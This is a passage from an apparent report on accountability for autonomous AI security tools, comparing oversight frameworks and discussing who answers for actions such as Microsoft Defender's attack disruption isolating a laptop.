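| Security Autonomy Matrix | The security leader | Beforehand, until the permission expires | The person named in the row |
| Principle from the Singapore meeting | The agent's developer and the organisation using it | At set points, fewer as the agent proves reliable | Shared among developers, users and platform providers |

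Naming one person lets everyone know whom to call, but that person may not control what went wrong. Prinos and Brush couldn't tell why Defender blocked far more in one test than in another with the same settings. If Microsoft had changed something, an accountable owner at a customer could have done little except remove the action from the envelope. SecODD's approach could assign part of the blame to the supplier, but only if the logs show which version of the software made the decision, and the supplier may hold those logs.

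Article 14 and Directive 3000.09 probably do not apply when a company's software isolates a laptop, and the other proposals are voluntary. Those proposals also assume that someone in the company made a decision, which may not be true of features that are on by default, such as Defender's attack disruption. Zeltser suggests starting the matrix with two or three rows for authority that a company's AI already has, which would at least bring such defaults to someone's attention.
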